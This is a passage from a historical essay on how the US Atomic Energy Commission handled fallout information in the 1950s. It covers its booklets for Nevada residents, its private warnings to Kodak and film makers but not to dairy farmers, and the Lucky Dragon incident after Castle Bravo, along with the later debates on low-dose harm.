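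The AEC did trust residents to protect themselves from blast. In 1955 it admitted that its blast warnings were "not fully effective" because they usually went out a few minutes before a shot, when most people were asleep. So it asked everyone nearby to expect a blast from every test and to open windows and doors without waiting for a warning. Because it also planned to announce the date of each shot, and usually the hour, residents could have taken similar precautions against fallout, such as wearing hats outdoors or bathing children who had been playing outside. Blast usually did no damage, yet the AEC asked for precautions at every test. It could have done the same for fallout, even though it might have argued that most tests left little fallout in most towns and a standing rule would trouble people for nothing.

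Jenkins called the advice to wait "patently absurd", but he overstated his case in a few places. The 1955 booklet gives two telephone numbers for the test organisation's information offices and tells readers to ask the operator for their local monitor, though Jenkins complained that it contained no numbers. He also found no hint in it that the first hours mattered, but the AEC wrote that the cloud's radioactivity "loses strength" with each minute and that people might have to stay indoors for a few hours until the fallout weakened. A careful reader could have worked out that speed mattered, even though the instructions told people to wait.

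### Where the AEC did better

The AEC told residents much more in these booklets than it had before 1955. The first booklet explained that fallout is heavier when a fireball touches the ground, and that the AEC would therefore fire at least four of the coming shots from 500-foot towers. It also reported that fallout had burned the skin of cattle and horses near the firing area, and mapped a network of monitoring stations. The warning system had improved since the Harry shot. Public Health Service officers were in charge of zones that now covered Washington County, which includes St. George, and the neighbouring counties of southern Utah.

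In January 1957 K. Hertford, an AEC official, wrote to General A. Starbird that "we cannot again avoid realistic discussion of the hazard" that the agency was asking residents to accept. The word "again" suggests he thought the AEC had avoided it before. The second booklet listed estimated doses for towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. *Cumulative Effective Biological Dose*, an official table of such estimates, covers all the Nevada tests up to October 1956 and lists totals of 0.4 r for Cedar City, 0.7 r for Caliente, 1.3 r for Alamo and 3.5 r for the tiny settlement of Carp. Most communities had received less than 1 r in six years, so a calm tone was reasonable for many readers.

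Foster's *Public Education and Information Plan for 1957 Nevada Tests* (1957) went further than the booklets. It provided for meetings with doctors and veterinarians, visits to towns to answer questions, and warnings of the radiation levels that nearby communities should expect. Anyone could ask for fallout readings after a shot. The 1954 committee had recommended most of this. One aim of the plan was to "allay unfounded fear". It required announcements during the tests to emphasise officials' precautions, but it did not call for any statement about the risk of cancer.

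Residents who wanted more information could look for it in print. The Nevada Test Organization's *Background Information on Nevada Nuclear Tests* (1957) summarised what officials had already released about the need for the tests, the controls at the site and public safety, and *The Effects of Atomic Weapons* was also available. These publications make it hard to argue that the AEC hid the basic science. There is a stronger case that it failed to warn people, because a parent who had read that fallout was harmless would have had little reason to look for a technical handbook.

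### False statements, misleading truths and omissions

A few of the AEC's statements were false. In 1955 it wrote that beta particles barely penetrate the skin and "produce no other damage to the body", which is wrong for anyone who breathes in or swallows the material that emits them. It also misreported the experts when it wrote that they accepted 0.3 r a week as free of hazard. Less than a year earlier, its own committee had accepted that there was "no threshold to significant injury", and Jenkins found it hard to identify any expert group that had endorsed the limit in those terms.

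The claim that no one near the site had been harmed is harder to classify. It may have been true of radiation sickness, but nobody could yet know about cancer. The 1957 version is worse, because the AEC wrote that its findings had "confirmed" that fallout had not injured anyone's health, when those findings were mostly radiation measurements and could not confirm that.

Other statements were true but misleading. In 1955 the AEC told the public that the limit for residents was a quarter of the limit for workers, because residents could receive 3.9 r a year and workers could receive 3.9 r every thirteen weeks. But a test series seldom lasted longer than thirteen weeks, and the safety rules allowed residents to receive the whole year's amount in a single exposure, so the two limits were nearly the same during any one series. In its 1957 booklet, the AEC explained that 3.9 r was "not a safety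 limit" and that someone who received more had not necessarily been injured, but it did not add that someone who received less was not necessarily safe. It also based its discussion of inherited damage on an average dose of 0.1 r over thirty years for the whole population, when many of the booklet's readers had already received at least ten times that amount in five or six years.

The AEC's omissions probably mattered most, because they affected what parents could do. In 1955 it cited pregnant women and young children as a reason for a stricter public limit, but it didn't explain that children faced a greater risk. Neither booklet included advice to give cows stored feed for a few weeks after a test, or to give children canned or powdered milk.

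In 1955 the AEC could fairly have answered that its scientists did not yet understand how much iodine reached children through milk. That answer is harder to accept for 1957. By then the contractor's manual listed iodine among the substances dangerous inside the body, and the AEC's own advisers had asked for research on it three years earlier. Yet when the AEC wrote about milk in the green booklet that spring, it discussed only strontium.

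## Why were film manufacturers warned and residents not?

From 1951 the AEC gave American makers of photographic film advance information about its tests and, for at least one test series, daily forecasts of where fallout would land. It gave nothing comparable to dairy farmers or parents. In the 1990s this became one of the best-known charges against the agency. The charge is broadly true, but the warnings were patchier than most later accounts suggest.

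### Fogged film in 1945

Radiation darkens film much as light does, so film manufacturers worried about radioactive dust before anyone had built an atomic bomb. According to ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)*, Kodak had learned before the war that recycled cardboard could contain traces of radium, so it had a mill in Indiana make its packaging from carefully chosen raw materials.

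In the late summer of 1945, spots appeared on X-ray film packed in board from a mill on the Wabash River at Vincennes, Indiana. The mill had made the board on 6 August, three weeks after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. J. H. Webb, a Kodak physicist, found that the spots gave off no alpha particles, which ruled out radium and other natural sources. Their beta activity halved about every thirty days, and chemical tests pointed to a rare-earth element. Both results fitted cerium-141, a product of nuclear fission. Webb concluded that the wind had carried debris from the test to Indiana, where it entered the mill with the river water.

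Some later accounts, including Imaging Resource's *Not-so-secret atomic tests* (2013), name iodine-131 as the contaminant, but its eight-day half-life does not fit Webb's measurement. So people learned from the incident that fallout travels a long way, but nothing about iodine or milk.

Webb thought the finding sensitive and did not publish it until 1949. Weapons scientists knew of it by 1947, when a consultant at Los Alamos wrote to him asking for details. Others had guessed. Time reported that Chauncey Suits of General Electric told reporters that isotopes from the bombs were probably falling on Kodak, and that Kodak replied that it had once had some trouble with radium. Kodak also fitted air samplers to the ventilation intakes of its buildings so it could detect the next fallout itself.

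### Snow in Rochester

The first Nevada test took place on 27 January 1951. A few days later, snow fell on Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its headquarters, and Geiger counters at the plant showed 25 times the normal level of radiation. The film manufacturers' trade association put the reading at 10,000 counts a minute, compared with 400 for other recent snow. Such counts depend on the instrument and do not give a dose, but the increase was unmistakable.

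*A-bomb tests sent radiation by snow throughout Northeast* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1976 speech in which Merril Eisenbud, who worked in the AEC's New York office, described the day. Kodak had telephoned the University of Rochester, whose staff checked the snow and confirmed that it was radioactive. Harry Blair, a project director there, then called Eisenbud's office to ask what to do.

The AEC told the Associated Press that it was investigating and that the reports indicated "no possibility of harm to humans or animals". That was probably true for anyone who only walked through the snow, but the agency said it before finishing its investigation.

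Kodak complained to the AEC, both directly and through the National Association of Photographic Manufacturers, and threatened to sue. Ortmeyer and Makhijani (1997), quoting an internal AEC report of 17 January 1952, write in *Let Them Drink Milk* that the AEC agreed to give the company "advance information on future tests", including where it expected radioactive material to fall. Kodak had this promise within about a year of the first Nevada explosion.

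### What the companies received

By 1954 Eisenbud was running the AEC's Health and Safety Laboratory in New York. William Babbitt, the association's secretary, had complained to him about the information provided that spring. Eisenbud (1954) explained the arrangement to Bugher, the AEC's senior medical official, in *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* on 28 May, and conceded that Babbitt's complaint had some merit.

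Information reached the industry by two routes once the AEC's Division of Military Application had approved it. Secret and confidential material went to a technical committee of industry scientists with security clearances, and less sensitive material went to Babbitt. The companies most wanted to know when each test series would begin and end, so they could schedule production around it.

The arrangement worked well in the spring of 1953. For several days after each explosion, Eisenbud's staff spoke daily, including weekends, with the Weather Bureau and Babbitt. They told Babbitt where the cloud was likely to go and where fallout would probably come down, dry or in rain.

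This series included Nancy, Simon and Harry, and for most of it the AEC gave the public only reassurances. The forecasts would have been little use to St. George, which the cloud from Harry reached in under four hours, but they could have helped people much farther away. After Simon, a rainstorm brought down so much fallout around Albany, New York, that students in a college radiochemistry class saw readings up to 1,000 times normal.

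In 1954 the AEC moved its tests to the Pacific for the year and told the industry far less. It warned of contaminated areas only occasionally, "usually after the contamination had begun". One maker of photographic paper heard that the tests would last until the end of June and decided it could not wait, although they were actually about to finish. It started production just before a late warning about contaminated rain, and had to test its product and throw out the spoiled lots. Another company shut down twice because of contaminated water when the AEC had told the industry to expect no significant fallout. The AEC also sent a confidential prediction of the end date to a Dr. Webb on the technical committee, probably the same physicist. Eisenbud thought Webb must have read the news in the papers before the letter arrived.

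The popular version of the story leaves out this bad year. Wald (1997), in *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout*, reported that the AEC had "regularly warned" the companies through most of the 1950s. Thomas Dufficy, who led the trade association in 1997, confirmed that officials used to call after any release of radiation, including foreign tests. But he was probably describing a later and better service, since he joined the association only in 1967, and in 1954 Eisenbud was still suggesting that the AEC consider sharing information about foreign tests.

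The arrangement was also less secret than the story implies. Ortmeyer and Makhijani took some of their evidence from a semiannual report, published in January 1957, in which the AEC described giving film makers forecasts of contaminated areas and up to four months' notice of tests. The AEC hid the details of particular tests, but anyone who read its reports could have learned that it was helping the industry.

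### Why Kodak got an answer

Kodak could put a dollar figure on the damage. It told the AEC that its measurable losses since the start of 1951 came to $276,701, roughly $3 million in today's money. It could also trace a spoiled batch of film to its cause within weeks, which no family could do with a cancer.

The company could also detect fallout without being told by the AEC. It had counters, air samplers and physicists, and its own film detected radiation. Some people near the test site had Geiger counters too, but they had no laboratory to interpret the readings.

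All this made the threat to sue credible. Kodak might still have lost, since the government immunity that later defeated the Utah plaintiffs could also have protected the AEC from Kodak. But even a failed lawsuit would have drawn attention to fallout on the other side of the country from Nevada. Kodak also had political access, and sent its account of the problem to Congressman Sterling Cole, chair of the joint committee that oversaw the AEC.

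The lawsuit explains why the AEC helped Kodak, but not why it helped nobody else. The more important difference was probably that the AEC could warn the film industry in private, by telling only Babbitt and a few scientists with clearances. Kodak already had experience of secret work from running a uranium plant at Oak Ridge for the wartime bomb project. The AEC could not have warned dairy farmers and parents without telling the whole country that fallout was worth avoiding. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa told Wald that he could only surmise that officials "didn't want any public reaction against the atomic tests". His guess fits the fear of panic that the AEC's own committee recorded in 1954.

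In 1953 the AEC told the companies where fallout was likely to land and let them decide whether to stop production. They did not have to prove that the level was dangerous. The AEC mostly gave residents only its conclusion that they were safe.

### What a warning about milk could have achieved

Film makers often needed only to wait. According to Wald, a company that had been warned could set suspect materials aside for a few months while the iodine-131 decayed. Families could have done the same with milk. With iodine-131's half-life of eight days, the fraction left after *t* days is

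(1/2)^(*t*/8)

After 56 days, or seven half-lives, 1/128 of the radioactive iodine remains. A dairy could have turned contaminated milk into powder or cheese and sold it two months later with almost none left in it. Meanwhile, children could have drunk canned or powdered milk made before the test, or fresh milk from cows eating stored hay.

Suppose all the iodine lands on a pasture on one day, and a child who keeps drinking the milk would receive 100 rad to the thyroid. That is a little less than the 120 rad a 1966 AEC study estimated for infants in St. George. The table shows what happens if the parents stop giving the child fresh milk and start again on day 56.

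| Days before the family stops | Dose avoided (rad) | Dose received (rad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 3 | 76 | 24 |
| 8 | 49 | 51 |
| 16 | 24 | 76 |

The real figures would differ somewhat. Rain and new growth also remove iodine from grass, so the early days matter more. But iodine takes a day or two to build up in milk, which gives a family slightly more time.

Unlike a warning to stay indoors, a warning about milk is still useful a week later, so the AEC could not have objected that it would come too late. Even the late warnings that annoyed film manufacturers in 1954 would have helped someone feeding a small child.

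A better defence is that the AEC did not know enough about iodine, and for the first few years this is largely convincing. When the agency made its promise to Kodak in 1951, it had little evidence about milk. Ortmeyer and Makhijani list the main evidence that followed. In 1953 researchers at Hanford, the AEC's plutonium works in Washington State, fed iodine-131 to sheep, measured it in their milk and inferred that it would also turn up in cows' milk products. The following year a British dairy journal warned that cows grazing near a nuclear accident might take in enough radioactive iodine to endanger people who drank their milk. In 1955 scientists from the company that ran Hanford told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air had to be cut by a factor of ten thousand to protect grazing animals, and by about as much to protect people who drank their milk.

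Ortmeyer and Makhijani conclude that the AEC knew about the danger from milk during most of the years of testing. That is probably too strong for 1953, but much fairer from 1955. A result in a Hanford laboratory report does not show that the people planning tests in 1953 understood the danger, and Bugher mentioned neither iodine nor milk in his advice that September. In 1957, after a fire at the Windscale nuclear plant released radioactive iodine, British officials ordered dairies to dump milk from an area of 200 square miles. American officials never gave such an order after a Nevada test. Paul Tompkins, chairman of the Federal Radiation Council, which set federal radiation standards, later told Congress that keeping milk off the market would have caused malnutrition. A long ban might have done so if nothing replaced the milk, but stored milk or stored feed would have avoided the problem.

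### Was film simply more sensitive than people?

The AEC's defenders can reply that radiation can damage film at levels that do people no harm. A speck of fallout in a cardboard box lies close to the film for weeks and leaves a mark, while the same speck on someone's coat gives them almost no dose. The AEC estimated in 1956 that the total gamma dose from all the tests so far was below 0.05 r in most of the American places it monitored away from the test site. People receive about twice that amount from natural sources each year. So the AEC's warning to Kodak does not show that it secretly believed people in Rochester were in danger.

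This reply works for radiation from outside the body but not for milk. Cows and then children's thyroids concentrate the iodine, so a low gamma reading did not mean that the milk was safe. In Salt Lake City, the AEC put the highest possible gamma dose up to 1956 at 0.16 r. The National Cancer Institute later estimated a dose of 13 rad to a young child's thyroid there, about eighty times as much, though the comparison is rough because the second figure covers a longer period and a single organ.

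Rain brought down much of the fallout that affected film makers and dairies far from Nevada. A paper mill could therefore have used a forecast of contaminated rain to decide when to stop using its water, and a farmer could have used one to decide when to bring in the cows. Such forecasts were often wrong, as the company that shut down twice in 1954 found. But a farmer who acted on a false alarm would have used up only a few weeks' worth of stored hay.

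### The story returns in 1997

The government declassified the AEC's papers on the film industry in the 1980s, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary later made them public. In 1994 Deseret News reported on the snow at Rochester, but the story drew national attention only in the autumn of 1997. By then the National Cancer Institute had released the first results of its long-delayed iodine study, and Ortmeyer and Makhijani had compared the warnings given to Kodak with the evidence about milk. Wald's article appeared on 30 September, the day before a Senate hearing on the institute's findings.

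Harkin had grown up in a part of Iowa with heavy fallout. Surgeons had removed part of his thyroid, and his brother had died of thyroid cancer the year before, though Harkin said he did not know what had caused his own illness. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998) records what he told the hearing: "The Government protected rolls of film, but not the lives of our kids." He asked where the maps for dairy farmers had been.

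He exaggerated when he said that officials had "all the information about hot spots", since the AEC had often failed to predict them even for the film industry. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada was more forgiving, arguing in a written statement that well-meaning scientists and politicians had assured themselves, as well as the public, that the risk was negligible.

Harkin asked the witnesses why the government had told Kodak and not the public, but none of those who answered had been involved in the decision. Joseph Lyon, who had studied leukaemia in Utah, could only assume that officials feared a dispute over safety would close the test site. Andrea McGuire, a doctor from Des Moines, spoke about her mother-in-law, who felt she had harmed her children by giving them cow's milk. McGuire thought it would have helped her mother-in-law to know.

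## How did the Lucky Dragon bring fallout into the open?

Kodak's physicists detected fallout with their own instruments and then settled the matter with the AEC in private. In March 1954 a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, carried fallout into the port of Yaizu, where the AEC could not control who examined it or what they published. Eleven months later the AEC told the American public how far one hydrogen bomb could spread deadly radiation.

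### Fifteen megatons instead of six

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which heavy forms of hydrogen combine and release energy. The United States exploded its first full-scale device, code-named Mike, in November 1952 at Enewetak in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. Mike yielded more than ten megatons (a megaton equals the energy of a million tons of TNT), but the AEC kept it largely out of public view. Hewlett and Holl report in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, 1952-1960* that the weather held the cloud over the Pacific for seven days and that almost no fallout came down nearby. The AEC planned to announce only that the tests had included "experiments contributing to thermonuclear weapons research".

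Mike weighed 82 tons and needed refrigeration equipment, so no bomber could carry it. The next series, Castle, tested a solid fuel instead. On 1 March 1954 the first Castle shot, Bravo, exploded on a reef at Bikini, another atoll in the Marshalls. Its designers thought the most likely yield was six megatons, but it produced 15. The explosion vaporised about ten million tons of sand, coral and water, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). As in the Nevada tower shots, radioactive fragments condensed onto the debris, which fell while it was still intensely radioactive.

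The crews of the test fleet, about thirty miles away, soon measured radiation of up to 5 r an hour on their decks. They turned on sprays to wash the ships and stayed below in stifling heat for more than four hours. Dunning, aboard one of the ships, received only 0.15 r.

The extent of the fallout was a real surprise. Dunning recalled one theory that a large surface burst would drop intense fallout only close by and send the rest into the stratosphere, and the Mike test had seemed to support it. The scientists still insisted on plans to evacuate nearby atolls, though the military thought them hardly necessary.

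Before the test, the Navy declared a "danger area" of at least 57,000 square miles around the site. According to Hewlett and Holl, officials set its eastern edge mainly for security, to keep foreign ships from gathering information about the bomb. They also left out two inhabited atolls to the east, whose people Bravo would expose to fallout along with the fishermen, because including the atolls would have meant moving their residents for the whole test series. Hewlett and Holl call the name "danger area" misleading to that extent. A ship's captain would naturally have taken the edge of the area as the limit of the danger.

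### The crew and the ash

The *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 82 nautical miles from Bikini. That was 14 miles outside the danger area, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The men saw the flash and heard the explosion. Fallout reached the boat around an hour and a half after the test, according to the Nuclear Museum. It was a white powder that came down like snow.

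The fishermen suspected a nuclear test, but they did not know that one was due or that the powder could hurt them. They feared that the Americans might detain them or sink the boat, so they gave no hint of what had happened until they got home. On the way their skin became irritated, they felt sick and their hair fell out. They reached Yaizu on 14 March, and within days they were all in hospital.

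Eisenbud, the AEC's health and safety chief, flew to Japan later that month. He noted estimates that the crew had received about 70 r but warned that the true dose could be two, ten or a hundred times higher. The National Security Archive cites later research that put the dose at 290 r, well into the range that causes radiation sickness.

The American sailors avoided most of their potential dose because they knew what was falling on them. The comparison is rough because the fishermen may have met heavier fallout, but they also lived with the ash for two weeks. If all the ash had settled by four hours after the explosion, then by the decay rule given earlier, about 45 per cent of their two-week dose would have come after the first day. A radio warning even a day late, with advice to hose down the boat and wash, could have prevented much of that.

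Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died in September 1954 of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse. Japanese and American doctors disagreed about the cause, partly because he had received blood transfusions, which can transmit hepatitis.

### What Strauss said on 31 March

The AEC learned about the boat from news reports on 15 March. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already left to watch the second Castle test. He advised the White House from the Pacific that reports of injuries to the Marshall Islanders were exaggerated and that nobody had verified the claims about the fishermen. President Eisenhower repeated only the point about exaggeration to reporters on 24 March.

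A week later Eisenhower brought Strauss to meet the press, calling this an innovation (White House, *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference*, 1954). In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), Strauss clearly explained how a burst near the ground sucks up material that later falls out, but he was much less reliable about the consequences.

| Subject | Strauss on 31 March | Evidence at the time | Later evidence |
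|---|---|---|---|
| Boat's position | It "must have been well within the danger area" | The ship's log and the crew placed it just outside | Nothing has supported Strauss |
| Yield | About double the estimate | Test data gave two and a half times the likeliest figure | No change |
| Skin injuries | Probably chemical, from the coral | The men had also lost hair and felt sick | Research put the dose at about 290 r |
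| Blood | Counts similar to those of American weather staff exposed on a nearby atoll | Japanese doctors had limited American access to the patients | By May the AEC's medical staff would not assume that everyone would recover |
| Fish | Contamination only in the boat's open hold | American inspectors had found none in Pacific shipments | A cannery found three radioactive tuna |
| Sea water | No detectable radioactivity beyond 500 miles | This was a prediction | A Japanese research ship detected it farther away that summer |

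Strauss's claim that the boat was inside the danger area is the clearest error, and Hewlett and Holl call it a "clearcut misstatement". He based it on a remark attributed to the skipper, that the sound of the explosion came six minutes after the flash. Sound travels a nautical mile in a little over five seconds, so a six-minute delay would put the boat about 67 nautical miles from the explosion. The eastern edge of the danger area was only about 59 nautical miles from the explosion.

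The skipper's remark suggested that the boat was outside the area. The delay alone does not show the boat's direction, and a boat 67 miles to the west would have been inside. But Air Force crews had tracked the main cloud slightly north of east, and a boat covered in ash must have been beneath it.

Strauss privately told the president's press secretary that the *Lucky Dragon* was probably a "Red spy ship". The American embassy in Tokyo even asked about the crew's politics and whether they listened to communist radio stations, but the Japanese Foreign Ministry found no communist connections. On 12 April the Embassy of Japan addressed Strauss's remarks about the boat and its crew in its *Aide-Memoire* (1954).

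Strauss blamed the burns on the coral, which was somewhat plausible because great heat turns coral into caustic lime. But lime does not cause hair loss, and the AEC knew that fallout had burned cattle and horses near its Nevada test site. Strauss also argued that the injuries could not be radiation burns because they were already healing, but mild radiation burns heal too.

He blamed the fallout on the wind, which "failed to follow the predictions". This is partly true, but there had been warning signs. *The Bravo Accident* reports that forecasters had downgraded the outlook to "unfavorable" at midnight before the shot, and that the task force had ordered its ships 50 miles farther out. Hewlett and Holl, however, write that commanders found the weather acceptable if not ideal and feared a long, expensive delay. The National Security Archive interprets Kunkle and Ristvet's 2013 study, *Castle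 Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, as showing that the volcano-like explosion, not a change of wind, dropped so much fallout nearby.

On 8 May the State Department sent its Tokyo embassy an estimate by the AEC's medical division. The division concluded from urine samples and blood counts that the men had taken radioactive material into their bodies, and that it was "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover". Officials began drafting a statement in case one of them died. They gave the estimate to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC but asked its members to keep it quiet, and the public still had only Strauss's reassurances.

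### How scientists read the ash

Fallout contains evidence of the bomb that made it. The AEC refused to tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash, so Japanese chemists collected some from the Lucky Dragon and identified its contents themselves.

Kenjiro Kimura, a radiochemist at the University of Tokyo, and his colleagues separated the ash chemically and identified its isotopes by their radiation and half-lives. One isotope was uranium-237, which has a half-life of just under seven days. It forms when a very fast neutron hits uranium-238, the common form of uranium, and knocks out another neutron. Fission produces few neutrons fast enough to do this, but fusion can produce many.

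A large amount of uranium-237 suggested that fusion neutrons had struck a great deal of uranium-238, which such neutrons also split. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, used Japanese measurements to reconstruct the design. He correctly concluded that a fission bomb had set off fusion, which had then split a thick uranium casing. About ten of Bravo's 15 megatons came from fission. At the handbook figure of two ounces per kiloton, that left more than half a ton of radioactive fragments.

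The uranium casing, a design secret, was the reason the bomb produced so much fallout. Anyone who assumed a hydrogen bomb got nearly all its energy from fusion, which makes no fission fragments, would have badly underestimated the danger.

### The case for withholding bomb data

The AEC had good reasons to worry about the ash. Bravo had shown that solid fuel worked, which opened the way to hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The Soviet Union had tested a device that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared the Soviets would gain nuclear superiority by 1958. A rival who knew which design had worked could avoid years of failed experiments. Rotblat's success confirmed that an outsider could learn a lot from fallout.

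American experts also told the Japanese doctors that they did not need to know the composition of the ash to treat the crew. This was probably correct for burns and low blood counts, since treatment depended on the symptoms. It was less convincing for material inside the body, where each element collects in different organs and leaves at a different rate. Withholding the composition did less to keep it secret once Japanese scientists had samples, because Japan had no atomic secrecy law and anyone could read what they published.

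The AEC also had a security reason to hide the date of each test, but not to keep the danger area small. After Bravo, the task force enlarged the area to about 570,000 square miles and continued testing. It could have set a larger area before the first shot without announcing a date, although this would have closed more fishing grounds and required evacuating inhabited atolls. Strauss's claim about where the boat had been wasn't needed to protect any design secret either.

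### Tuna, petitions and a payment

Fallout frightened many Japanese people because fish was a staple of their diet. In 1954, inspectors condemned tuna from hundreds of boats. Tamaki Uemura, who led the Japanese Young Women's Christian Association, wrote to the president's wife about the damage to fishing. She also asked why American officials had questioned what Japanese doctors said about the crew.

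In July a Food and Drug Administration official told the State Department about three radioactive tuna that a West Coast cannery had found among imports from Japan. Their skulls and bones were radioactive, so they had probably eaten other contaminated fish. The three tuna posed little danger to American shoppers, but their discovery contradicted what Strauss had said about the catch. The department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo for the time being.

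Meanwhile, people in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, had started a petition against hydrogen bombs. By August 1955 more than 30 million people, about a third of Japan's population, had signed similar petitions. Many remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Hewlett and Holl note that they directed surprisingly little of their anger at the United States.

The two governments discussed compensation for months. According to the American ambassador, Prime Minister Yoshida had almost agreed in July to ask for $4.2 million before his Foreign Ministry argued for $1 million. After Kuboyama's death, the United States gave his widow a million yen, about $2,800. In January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests, without accepting legal liability.

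### The argument over publishing fallout data

Some people inside the American programme had wanted more openness before Bravo. In the summer of 1953 Willard Libby, a University of Chicago chemist who advised the AEC, called a secret conference in California on fallout. He accepted that measurements from the first few days after a test had to stay secret because they could give away the weapon's design. But he argued that scientists could study long-lived strontium-90 in public. A worldwide survey would be easier to run that way.

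Libby had offered a workable way to separate bomb design from public health. AEC officials found his ideas "stimulating" but impractical, and rejected them partly because they thought singling out strontium in an open study might cause undue alarm. The survey went ahead in secret as Project Sunshine.

On 24 May 1954 General Fields showed the commissioners a map of Bravo's fallout laid over the eastern United States, as if the bomb had exploded in Washington. People in the Washington and Baltimore area would have received a lifetime dose of 5,000 r. The dose would have been more than 1,000 r in Philadelphia and more than 500 r in New York, enough to kill half the people who stayed fully exposed. A band of about 100 r reached through New England towards Canada. The AEC classified the map as secret and showed it to very few people besides the commissioners.

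The map could have helped anyone planning for war, since people far from a target had time to find shelter. A detailed fallout pattern might also have helped an expert estimate how much of the bomb's yield came from fission. But outsiders were already making estimates. In the autumn of 1954 the American physicist Ralph Lapp explained the danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* without access to the secret map.

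On 15 February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) released *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*. The report described an area of about 7,000 square miles downwind of Bravo, almost as large as New Jersey, where survival might have depended on leaving quickly or taking shelter. It also discussed inherited damage, radiation inside the body and fallout from tests in Nevada. Three days later the AEC began a new series of tests there.

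The draft *Suggested Foreword by Admiral Strauss for AEC Basic Statement* gives an idea of how the AEC wanted readers to see the release. In it, Strauss claimed that the government's policy since December 1953 had been to give people "maximum knowledge" of the dangers of nuclear war. That claim is hard to reconcile with the secret map. Still, the report described a specific danger and told readers how to protect themselves, which the AEC had seldom done for people near its Nevada site.

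### Was independent measurement enough?

Secrecy seems to have failed because people outside the AEC's control could measure fallout for themselves. The contrast with Mike supports this. The two devices were similar in scale, but no ash from Mike reached a foreign port, and the AEC kept that test mostly quiet.

However, measurement alone had not been enough to make fallout public before, as Kodak's long silence about the 1945 test had shown. The *Lucky Dragon* returned to Japan, where skilled radiochemists were free to publish and newspapers were eager to print their findings. Its crew were also visibly ill, which made official reassurance much harder to believe than it had been in St. George.

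Scientists in Tokyo could identify the isotopes in the ash, but they could not map the whole fallout pattern or learn what American officials privately thought of the crew's chances. Outsiders made the AEC's silence harder to defend, but the AEC still decided when to release most of its own data.

### The dispute over small doses

The 1955 report did not settle whether small doses, spread over millions of people, caused harm. In April 1955 Hermann Muller, a geneticist who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations, lectured on the subject in Washington. He thought that tests caused some inherited damage, but that it was extremely small and nobody could trace it to particular people. He supported testing because he believed it was the best way to prevent a nuclear war.

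The AEC nevertheless had Muller's paper removed from the speaking programme of a United Nations conference in Geneva that summer. It explained that the paper mentioned the bombing of Hiroshima, which was not a peaceful use of atomic energy. Hewlett and Holl think Strauss acted mainly because of Muller's communist sympathies in the 1930s, though they do not rule out that he wanted to avoid the topic. Muller attended anyway and sat in silence while the other scientists gave him a standing ovation. The AEC had lost a witness who could have both admitted the harm and defended the tests.

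Libby, who had joined the Commission in 1954, became its main scientific defender. In April 1957, Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel peace laureate, called for an end to testing. Libby replied publicly that fallout exposures were far too small to produce observable effects in the population. He argued that people should weigh this small risk against the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union.

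Libby could be right that fallout would have no "observable" effect even if it was killing people. Suppose that 10,000 people in a country die of leukaemia each year. Chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 100, so an extra 50 deaths from fallout could not be detected in the statistics. His argument about the Soviet Union was stronger because it could hold even if fallout did some harm, but it depended on the public knowing roughly how large that harm might be.

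Congress took up the question that spring. In a letter to Strauss, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957) set out plans for eight days of open hearings between 27 May and 7 June. It wanted witnesses to separate their results from their conclusions and to explain what they did not know. Topics included inhaled or swallowed iodine, strontium in food, and ways people could reduce their exposure.

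The committee planned to call 14 witnesses from the AEC and its laboratories, so the agency still supplied much of the expertise. But outside scientists also testified, including Edward Lewis, a geneticist who had just published evidence that leukaemia might rise in proportion to dose. Witnesses largely agreed that any dose could cause mutations, but disagreed about whether there was a dose below which radiation would not cause leukaemia or bone cancer. Bugher had raised that question inside the AEC in 1953, and now the public could hear experts argue about it.

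### The test ban

The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing on 2 April 1954, a month after Bravo. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea within weeks because they thought the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but Soviet tests resumed in September 1961 and American tests soon followed.

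In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The National Security Archive traces the movement behind it partly to Bravo, though nine years had passed and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both sides a more urgent reason to agree. The treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's border. Both sides could therefore keep developing weapons while people breathed and ate far less fallout, and foreign chemists had far less of it to analyse.

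## What became of studies that pointed to harm?

Foreign chemists could analyse ash that reached their own ports, but most of the evidence about harm in Utah and Nevada came from people whom the American government employed or paid. Some of them reported that fallout had killed sheep or given children large thyroid doses, or that leukaemia was unusually common downwind, and AEC officials resisted each time. Officials suppress a finding when they knowingly keep it from people entitled to it. Critics often call all of this resistance suppression, but a slow release, an unfriendly review or a real disagreement about the evidence is not suppression, though any of these can also leave the public uninformed.

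### The sheep of 1953

In the spring of 1953, ranchers had 11,710 sheep on land from 40 miles north of the test site to 160 miles east of it. By the end of the summer, 1,420 ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs had died. These figures come from *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982). Christensen, a federal judge in Utah, heard the ranchers' case twice, 26 years apart.

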